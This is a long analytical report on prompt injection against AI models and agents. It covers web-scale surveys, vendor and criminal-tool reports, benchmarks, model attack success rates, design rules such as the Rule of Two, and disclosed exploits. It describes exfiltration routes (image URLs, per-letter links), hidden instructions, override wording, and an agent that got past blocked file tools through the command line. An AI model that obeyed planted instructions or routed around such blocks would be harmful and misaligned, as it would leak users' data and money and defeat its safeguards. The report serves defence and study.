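Researchers can search public web pages for prompt injections, whereas jailbreaking usually requires an account, so AI companies can find jailbreaks in their own records. Khodayari and colleagues checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,387 injections. Most seem to come from site owners who want to annoy, block or detect AI systems, and very few are meant to steal anything.

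### How to search a billion pages

Running a language model over every page would cost too much, so researchers start by searching for a list of phrases. Khodayari and colleagues collected known attack wording from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 phrases. They searched for these in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To reach servers that no other site links to, they also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan internet addresses.

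The phrases matched 31,206 times. Many matches were harmless, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection quote the same wording. Two reviewers grouped the matches by their surroundings and judged whether each was an instruction to a model or only a quotation of one. They judged 12,075 of the 27,860 matches on Common Crawl (43%) to be instructions. They counted every match in an HTTP header, a technical line that a server sends with a page, as an instruction because such wording is very unlikely to be there by accident.

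Google also began by searching for phrases in its own scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026. It then used its Gemini model to classify each match by intent and by whether the text was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

Both searches miss injections with unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media and all private email and documents. Khodayari and colleagues add that they could not detect instructions inside images, and that a site could show an injection only to AI agents and a clean page to the archive's crawler, so their count is a minimum.

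The phrase list also affects what the injections appear to have in common. About 99% of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed tell the model to drop its task and do something else, and 43% add jailbreak-style language, such as a claim that the model no longer has any restrictions. But the team had searched for well-known attack phrases, many of which give that same instruction to drop the task. The search could easily have missed a page that presents paying a fee as the next step of the agent's task.

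### How common they are

On Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages:

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million.

An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter a prompt injection about once every four months. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and most common on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among highly ranked sites.

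The injections are also very repetitive. They fall into 363 templates, and 54 of these cover 95% of cases. The most common one, which tells the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times, while 144 templates appeared only once.

This repetition makes it hard to say how many people are involved. Five of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one or two hosts, which are roughly individual websites. Another appeared about once on each of 1,018 hosts, half of the 2,042 in the collection. That pattern suggests a single operator or shared server software, so a fairly small number of people may have produced most of the injections.

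Site operators put 81% of the injections found in Common Crawl on their own pages. Another 18% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting jobs. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, so strangers rarely planted instructions on other people's sites, at least on public pages.

Archived copies show that 66% of the pages already had an injection a year earlier, so injections often stay up for a long time. The figure does not measure growth, because the researchers started from pages that had an injection in October 2025 and looked backwards. They would have missed any page whose owner had removed an injection before then.

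### Where the instructions are

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display: 51% were in HTTP headers, and others were in comments in the page's code or in structured data, which describes a page to search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues loaded those pages in January 2026, styling hid 2,703 of these instructions, for example by matching the text to the background or shrinking it to almost nothing. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were no longer there.

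Many of these injections may reach neither people nor models. People don't see a page's headers, and a model doesn't receive them if the agent's browsing tool passes on only the page's text.

### What site owners want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. The counts add up to more than 15,387 because some injections have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
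|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce nonsense or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protection of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on or reuse this page |
| Detection of bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a phrase that reveals an AI system |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Ignore the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise this product or cite this page |
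| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both kinds of injection. One injection tells the model to return random numbers, then says that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The owner is presumably trying to protect the site by spoiling the scraper's data, so real attacks probably make up a much smaller share of the injections than the disruption figure suggests.

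Some site owners use prompt injections to detect bots. One job advertisement tells AI assistants to start the application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it, and asks human readers to ignore the instruction. Other owners set a trap, such as telling the model to request a particular page and send its own name and the answer to a sum. If that page gets a visit, the owner knows that a model obeyed.

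These tests can be useful even if few models obey. An employer loses almost nothing when a model ignores the instruction, and a single application that opens with the phrase shows that its sender used a model. An instruction not to train on a page is much weaker, because a crawler that only saves pages for later training may have no language model running to obey it when it collects the page.

Using injections for promotion is closer to ordinary cheating. Some pages contain instructions to give only positive reviews, or claims that the page is the only source a model should trust. Another 48 injections promote job candidates, and one instructs a screening system to give the injection's author a perfect score and take points off everyone else.

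Most of the 13 attempts at data theft are crude. One is a request for the model to email its instructions and a limerick about cheese to a stranger.

### How often models obeyed

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked every answer by hand. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

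| Format | Obeyed | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, an outline of the page as the browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models did worst, obeying 8% of the time on plain text, while the other groups obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to what the model can see. In HTML, the model can see that an instruction is in a comment or an invisible element, which makes it look suspicious. Plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page.

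Some trials failed because the page was too long for the model, which lowered the HTML and raw-response rates but explains little of the gap. Excluding those trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4% and the raw-response rate to about 0.3%. The plain-text rate may even be too low. Converting a page to text normally discards headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the models in that format.

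The two closed models in the test, one of which was GPT-5.4, pointed out the injection in 25% of trials and followed it in 5 of 800. In six trials across the whole test, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

If a model follows 3.9% of these instructions and they appear on 8 pages per million, it will follow one about once in every three million random pages. Even then, the user would most likely get random numbers instead of a summary.

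An agent with tools could do more damage. The models in these trials could only write summaries, so the results do not show how often an agent would send money or delete files.

### What Google found

Google's findings were similar. It found many pranks, such as hidden text that changes an assistant's tone, and businesses trying to get assistants to recommend them. Some site owners only wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context. Google found less plain disruption than Khodayari and colleagues, whose study was dominated by it. This may be because Google describes searching the HTML and text of pages, while half of the injections in the other study were in headers.

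Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete a user's files. It judged these unsophisticated and thought the deletion commands unlikely to succeed. In 2025, security researchers had published working methods for stealing data, but Google saw no significant use of them. Most of the people behind the malicious pages seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. The most elaborate text Google describes was promotional and seemed to come from an automated tool for improving search rankings.

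Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It could also reflect one site adding a template to many pages. The increase is a reason to keep counting, but it is a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

### Reports from security companies

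Several security companies describe a more dangerous web. They sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to make the threat sound serious, but they also see pages and traffic that academic researchers do not.

The strongest case comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. The report also lists the company's products. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page selling "military glasses" that tried to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The page contained 24 separate injection attempts. Some were invisible to readers, some were encoded or written in several languages, and a script assembled others after the page loaded, when a security scan might already have finished.

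The scammer was clearly familiar with published methods. Putting many attempts on one page makes sense for someone who can't see which ones fail. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in actual use.

Unit 42 rates the severity of injections by what the attacker wants the model to do, because it has little information about which injections work. It therefore rates a hidden instruction to delete a model's database "critical" and the scam advertisement only "high". These ratings describe what would happen if a model with enough access followed the instructions, so a long list of critical findings need not mean that anyone is in much danger.

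The security company Forcepoint took a similar approach in April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages under headings such as financial fraud and data destruction, though several look much more innocent than those headings suggest. One blog asks AI systems to credit its author and mention cows repeatedly. Another page claims that the copyright owner forbids an answer, and it asks for a poem about corn. A third, which Sewani classifies as theft of a secret key, may well be part of a hacking contest, because it also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in such contests.

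A page that tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal is harder to excuse. Sewani calls it a weapon ready for immediate use because it gives an exact amount and steps. That may be right, but the text could also be a joke, and Sewani reports no victim.

Sewani also argues that shared templates on several sites suggest organised tools. This is less convincing given the larger study by Khodayari and colleagues, who found heavy reuse across thousands of pages but no sign of coordination. People could be copying a popular joke or notice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

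Check Point provides the least evidence for its warnings. In January 2026, SecurityBrief US reported the company's claim that attackers were already trying to extract agents' internal instructions and exploit their tools. In a post to customers, Check Point says that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts than direct ones in its data. The post gives no figures and ends by offering a 15-minute conversation about the company's products. The claim may be true, but a buyer can't learn much from it without knowing which systems and attacks the company counted.

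### Pages built to take money from agents

The best evidence of financially motivated attackers comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by another security company, Zscaler. It describes a website posing as the documentation for a piece of Python software. The site's owner had filled it with keywords so that it would rank high in the search results of a coding agent looking for help. The owner used hidden text and structured data to tell the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The key was fake. The same person had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites.

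This attack is better designed than most in the large surveys. It brings agents to the page and gives them a plausible reason to pay while they work on a related task. A phrase search could easily miss it.

Zscaler tested the page in a sandbox, with no real money, on an agent that could browse and make payments. The agent had no spending limit and was instructed to work independently. It paid when it ran on 4 of 26 models, two versions of Llama and two of Gemini, all now at least a generation old. Few careful developers would give an agent unlimited spending, but many reasonable limits would still allow a $3 payment. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen small amounts to stay within such limits and avoid fraud alerts.

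Zscaler overstates its results when it says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small amount the page asked for. The site also tries to charge human visitors, so even a matching payment would not prove that an agent had paid.

Zscaler also found a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, with hidden text instructing models to rank it as the official site. When the agent had the real site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the agent a trusted list of addresses, even if the model itself is no harder to fool.

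### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell software for writing injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes tools, sold on closed criminal forums, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

The calendar tool is probably the most worrying. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings would read the hidden instruction without the user opening anything. In Proofpoint's example, the hidden instruction is to upload financial data to the attacker and then delete the instruction itself.

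News coverage in August made this look like a broader trend than the evidence supports. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, and Cybersecurity Dive both covered the tools, but the findings come from a single Proofpoint investigation. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would even read the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs. It also suspects that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

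Proofpoint's samples show that the tools can produce documents with hidden instructions, but not that any assistant follows them. Sellers on these forums have an incentive to exaggerate. In 2026, Sophos' *AI in the underground* surveyed other criminal tools advertised as using AI, but its researchers had not confirmed that the tools could do what the sellers claimed.

Even a mediocre tool could spread injections to criminals who can't write their own, and the seller could update it when defences improve.

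### Does Google's judgement still hold?

Google's judgement that web injections are unsophisticated still fits typical injections, but no longer the best ones. Nothing published since April suggests that pranks, notices and clumsy promotion no longer make up most injections on public pages. However, the scam advertisement combined many published methods before Google's post appeared, and the fake Python page used a believable story to reach agents that might be able to pay. Both seem to be the work of people after money, who have more reason than pranksters to keep improving their attacks.

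Google expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more useful targets and attackers can automate more of their work. Another scan of Common Crawl may be a poor way to find out whether that is happening, because three of the four kinds of tool that Proofpoint found produce emails, PDFs and calendar invitations. Attackers would mostly send these straight to their victims, so a public web archive would rarely contain them.

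## Prompt injections against agents that can act

When an attacker emails an instruction to someone's assistant, the damage depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the attacker the user's password reset messages. A program that only summarises the email can't read other messages or send any, so the worst result is a strange summary. An agent that can search the inbox and send email could find and forward those messages, which could give the attacker control of the user's bank account. Both systems may have the same chance p of following the instruction, but the harm h in the expected-harm formula is far greater for the agent.

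### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world

An agent can leak data without an email tool. If it can open a web address or load an image, it can put the stolen text in the address, and the attacker can read it in the web server's logs. The agent can also put the text in a link, which leaks it if the user clicks.

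Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Such a filter may still be worth having by the expected-harm standard, but an agent with no way to send data out can't leak it to any attacker.

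People can put the trifecta together without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, encourages users to combine tools from different makers. One tool might read private files and another might fetch web pages, and each could be fairly safe alone. GitHub's official MCP tool had all three capabilities by itself. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and propose code changes that exposed that code. A company can fix its own product, but it can't do much about a combination of tools that a user has assembled.

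### An attack on an email agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) explains the problem with an invented assistant called Email-Bot, which reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attack on it would go like this:

1. The attacker sends the user a spam email containing an instruction to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them.
2. The user asks Email-Bot to summarise the unread messages. The attacker's text enters the model's input along with the user's request.
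3. The model treats the instruction as part of its job and searches the inbox.
4. The model calls its email tool and sends the results to the attacker.

Meta describes three ways to break this chain. Email-Bot could read messages only from trusted senders, which would keep the instruction out. It could run without access to real private data, though it would then be useful only for testing. Or it could send messages to untrusted recipients only after the user has checked the draft.

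If an attacker emails 10,000 Email-Bot users and the model obeys 2% of the time, the attacker gets the contents of 200 inboxes. Training that halves the model's error rate would still leave 100. If Email-Bot can write only to people in the user's address book, the model still obeys 200 times, but an attacker outside the address book receives nothing. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account could still get the data, and the agent could still send phishing messages to the user's contacts.

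### The Rule of Two

Meta's general rule is that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

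Property C covers more than Willison's third capability, which concerns only theft. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do serious damage without telling the attacker anything. Meta gives three invented examples of how a developer might apply the rule:

| Agent | What it can do | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant (A and B) | Search the web and use the customer's private details | The customer confirms every booking or payment, and the agent cannot visit addresses it has composed itself |
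| Research assistant (A and C) | Read any web page and fill in forms | It uses an isolated browser without the user's logins |
| Internal coding agent (B and C) | Change a company's live systems | It reads only material from authors the company trusts |

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session. It could research a question on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens any internal files. The connection has to stay off after that, because any hostile text from the web is still in the model's input.

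Meta acknowledges that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give the user false information from a poisoned page. Another weakness is that users often seem to approve warnings without reading them. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's permission requests. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions, would have blocked 89% of the commands.

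Anthropic sells auto mode, and people may be less careful in a paid study than with their own files. Even so, human approval is a weak last defence if the agent asks for it every few minutes. It probably works better for rare, important actions, such as a large payment.

### Benchmarks and public contests

*AgentDojo*, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became a standard test for prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat accounts, and 629 security tests that each combine a user's task with an attacker's goal. A program, rather than a language model, judges each result by checking what changed in the account, such as whether money moved. The original attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the most capable agents, and a detector reduced this to 8%. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks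 later succeeded much more often on the same benchmark.

Microsoft and its partners tested adaptive attackers in a contest called LLMail-Inject, which began in December 2024. Participants sent emails to an imaginary user whose assistant could also send email, and they tried to make the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. A complete success had five parts:

1. The assistant retrieved the attacker's email.
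2. The defence failed to detect the attack.
3. The assistant sent a message.
4. The message went to the right address.
5. The message had the right content.

The contest drew 839 participants, who submitted 208,095 different attacks. An attack counted as successful only if all five of its parts succeeded. This is stricter than checking whether the model obeyed, because an attacker gains nothing if the assistant never finds the email or sends the data to a mistyped address. If each part had an 80% chance of success once the previous ones had succeeded, the whole attack would work only 33% of the time.

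The security company Gray Swan ran a larger contest in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, a little over 3%, got an agent to break its rules, but most of the rules were broken within 10 to 100 attempts. The contest included direct attacks by users, so these results don't measure prompt injection alone.

Gray Swan also ran the 2026 competition described earlier, which concentrated on indirect attacks and in which about 3% of attempts succeeded. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on it, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. This is realistic because most users read the answer and not the list of actions behind it. The models, scenarios and rules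 all changed between 2025 and 2026, so the similar success rates don't show that agents failed to improve.

### Figures for newer models

Developers have made their models harder to hijack. Google DeepMind tested Gemini in an email scenario with an automated attack that keeps only the promising texts. SecurityWeek reports that the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, and an attack that works half the time is still a serious problem.

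System cards, the safety test reports that companies publish with their models, show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and later the figures for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the figures for three versions of GPT-5.6 from an update that August.

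| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's agent tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's agent tests | Average per attempt | 3.32% |
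| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's agent tests | Average per attempt | 2.94% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while writing code, but attackers usually succeeded eventually when it operated a graphical interface. If all the graphical interface test cases had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the attackers' success rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. A company that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a computer.

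The coding results don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6, because the attack on Opus 4.8 came from an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan, and developers tend to use stronger attacks as their models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result so far on one of Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmarks.

OpenAI's models resist attacks from users much better than attacks in documents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which come through documents. The indirect rate was about 75 times as high. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that its successor, GPT-6 Sol, failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones in October. If OpenAI kept the tests the same, failures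 fell by about 80% on direct attacks but only about a quarter on indirect ones.

Indirect attacks may be harder to stop because agents often have good reasons to follow instructions in documents. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user's purpose, and an attacker can make a harmful step look like part of the job.

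The security company PromptArmor tests these attacks during long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its paper *FrontierBreach* describes the company's benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a model Google introduced in October 2026. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells protection against such attacks. If the claim is right, the lack of successful attacks on other benchmarks would have made Gemini's users too confident.

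Buyers can't easily compare companies because each one chooses its own test settings and attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a sensible way to measure one product's progress, but gives no success rates. Google simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without a new defence. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive test for comparing models, based on a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time.

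### A perfect score and a targeted attack

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent. It had paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running in auto mode.

A perfect score still leaves some uncertainty. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below

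3 / n,

with 95% confidence. For 720 attempts, this is about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios gives a limit of about 4%. Both limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test.

Later that month, the security researcher wunderwuzzi built an attack specifically for this product. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes asking the agent to summarise a website that then got it to run the attacker's code. The attack worked 60% to 80% of the time. The sample was small, but even a few successes show that the true rate for a targeted attack is far from zero.

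The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured how well the product handled a varied set of attacks, while wunderwuzzi looked for a gap in the product's defenses.

Willison had raised a similar worry before wunderwuzzi's test. A software package could tell a coding agent to use a second package to download files before running its test suite, and the second package could steal data. Downloading files is a normal step in setting up software, so a classifier that checks the command would be unlikely to block it. Willison and wunderwuzzi both recommend running agents where they can't reach anything valuable, even with auto mode on.

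### Flaws that researchers have demonstrated

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is probably the best-known flaw of this kind. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An attacker could email an employee instructions worded as if for a person, which helped the email get past Microsoft's filter. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and put private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, sending the data out.

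The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft had restricted which sites could supply images, but one of its own trusted services could forward an image request to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

Other researchers have found similar ways out of many products. Willison describes these six:

| Product | Data at risk | How it could get out |
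|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Sales contacts | An image from an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted |
| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | A client list | A search tool that also accepted web addresses |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Code and cloud passwords | A request-logging site on the default list of allowed sites |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | The user's files | An upload to Anthropic's own service, using the attacker's account |
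| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Links to download files | Images in emails that the agent sent to the user's own inbox |
| Claude chat, July 2026 | The user's name, city and employer | A series of links that spelled out the answer |

Most of these attacks depended on an ordinary security mistake as well as a model that followed planted instructions. In the Salesforce case, an attacker could have submitted the instruction through a public sales enquiry form, and the agent would have read it when a Salesforce user later asked about the enquiry. Researchers at Noma Security registered the expired domain and found the sales contacts in their server's logs.

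The Antigravity attack began with tiny text on a web page that posed as a technical guide. Antigravity, a program for writing code with AI, normally stops its agent from opening certain private files. When the file-reading tools were blocked, the agent found a way to read the passwords through the command line. A more capable model can be more dangerous in such an attack because it is better at getting around obstacles.

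Anthropic had designed Claude's web tool to prevent this kind of theft. The tool would open an address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, so Claude could not put private data in an address it made up. But the tool made an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic removed the exception.

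Companies usually fix such flaws by blocking the routes through which data can leak, which is easier than training a model to recognise every attack. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the web requests through which ChatGPT could leak data. A hidden instruction can still distort an answer. OpenAI recommends the mode for people at higher risk, because it also makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison points out that its existence suggests the normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

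Some attacks trigger actions instead of stealing files. Nassi, Cohen and Yair hijacked Google's Gemini assistants with emails and calendar invitations. When the user asked about the day's events, the assistant could switch on appliances in the user's home, start a video call that filmed the user, or reveal the user's location. The researchers reported the problem to Google, which added defences, and they now rate the remaining risk between very low and medium.

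The security company Tenable found that attackers could get text to Gemini without sending the victim any message. Web servers log a short description that each visitor's browser supplies, and an attacker can write anything there. If an administrator later asked Gemini to summarise the logs, Gemini would read the attacker's text. A developer who applies the Rule of Two therefore has to treat logs as untrustworthy input, even though they come from the company's own machines.

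In July 2026, four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one by Manifold Security against Claude for Chrome, which works inside a user's browser. Any other extension the user had installed could fake a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail. The attack needed no injected instruction, because Claude's extension did not check whether a person had clicked. The mistake was serious because the agent had access to private accounts.

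Another of the four attacks poisoned an agent's memory. If an agent saves an attacker's text and reads it in a later session, that session contains untrustworthy input from the start. A developer who counts only new input could wrongly conclude that the agent satisfies the Rule of Two.

### Attacks on coding agents and their users

Coding agents are attractive targets because they read other people's text, run commands and often have access to passwords. If an attacker can alter a popular package, every developer who installs it may become a victim. Real attackers tried to exploit this in three incidents in 2025 and 2026.

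In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The attacker got in because one of Amazon's GitHub access tokens had more permissions than it needed. Amazon then sent the altered version, a code editor extension, to its customers. According to Amazon, a syntax error kept the code from running, and no customers lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

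An attack on Cline, another coding agent, did reach users. Cline's developers used a language model to sort new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the model could run commands after reading the report's title. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a malicious title could hijack the model. The automated job that ran the model shared stored files with the job that published new versions of Cline, so an attacker could use those files to steal the publishing credentials.

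Cline's developers removed the sorting system after Khan published the flaw in February 2026, but they failed to cancel one of the exposed credentials. Eight days later, someone used it to release a version that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it. Khan says the attacker found a test of the flaw in a public repository and used it against Cline.

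The known losses were small because OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have used the same credentials to release something much worse. The attacker got in through the language model, then reached Cline's users because of two ordinary failures, the shared files and the forgotten credential.

The largest confirmed theft of the three involved Nx, a popular tool for building software. In August 2025, attackers stole the credentials for publishing Nx by exploiting an automated job on GitHub that ran part of a proposed change's title as a command. They then released versions containing malware. On each developer's machine, the malware looked for coding agents such as Claude Code, turned off their permission requests, and prompted them to find files that might contain passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It posted what it collected in public repositories under the victims' accounts.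 The security company GitGuardian counted more than 2,000 different passwords and keys.

The Nx attack was not a prompt injection in the usual sense, because the malware was already running on the victim's computer when it prompted the agent. The malware could have searched for the files without AI, as it did for some of the credentials, but using an agent saved the attackers from writing a search program that could recognise every kind of secret.

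Attackers have also targeted agents that can make payments. One example is the fake licence key that Zscaler found, which has no confirmed victims. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and he worried that companies would not take the risk seriously until somebody had.

A company can limit its losses by giving agents fewer permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login gets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it may take there. For coding agents, Willison recommends giving them only passwords to test accounts with strict spending limits. If an attacker steals the password to a test account with a $50 limit, the company loses at most $50 and some test data.

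## Where laboratory attacks and observed attacks differ

Laboratory tests use more optimised strings and fewer false pretexts than attackers of real products seem to. A system can resist one kind of attack and be weak against another, so the mix of attacks in a test can determine which of two systems looks safer.

### How the mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company is choosing between two systems, A and B, and knows how often each kind of attack gets through:

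| Kind of attack | Success against A | Success against B | Share of laboratory mix | Share of field mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 60% | 5% | 70% | 1% |
| Copied templates | 5% | 15% | 20% | 79% |
| Multi-turn pretexts | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

To get the overall success rate, multiply each kind's success rate by its share of the mix and add up the results. With the laboratory mix, A scores

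0.70 × 60% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.10 × 20% = 45%,

and B scores 9.5%. With the field mix, A scores

0.01 × 60% + 0.79 × 5% + 0.20 × 20% = 8.6%,

and B scores 17.9%. The laboratory test makes A look almost five times as easy to attack as B, but attackers in the field would succeed about twice as often against B.

B is 55 percentage points better than A on optimised strings and 10 points worse on each of the other two kinds of attack. A is therefore safer if optimised strings make up less than 10 / (55 + 10), or about 15%, of attacks. The company only needs to know whether their share of attacks in the field is above or below 15%.

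Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing success rates that measure different things. Their example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. Comparing B's laboratory score of 9.5% with A's field score of 8.6% would be the same kind of mistake.

### The two kinds of attack side by side

| | Laboratory attacks | Observed attacks | Why they differ |
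|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Optimised strings, ciphers, automated rewriting, templates | Copied templates, false pretexts, divided tasks, plain commands | A researcher needs a new method, and other attackers only need one that works |
| Aim | A fixed list of forbidden requests or actions | Offensive text, propaganda, fraud and hacking; on web pages, mostly disruption | A fixed list makes results comparable, and attackers want something they can use |
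| Target | Often a small open-weight model | A commercial product with monitoring, or any agent that reads a page | Open models are cheap to test and nobody can ban the researcher |
| Attempts | A set number, from one to hundreds of thousands | As many as the provider allows, or one fixed text that many agents read | Failed attempts cost a researcher only computing time |
| Feedback | A judge's score, token probabilities or gradients | The visible answer, or often nothing for planted text | Researchers control the target |
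| Success | A judge calls the answer harmful, or a program detects the action | The attacker gets money, data or usable help | Researchers cannot carry out the crime to see whether the help was any good |

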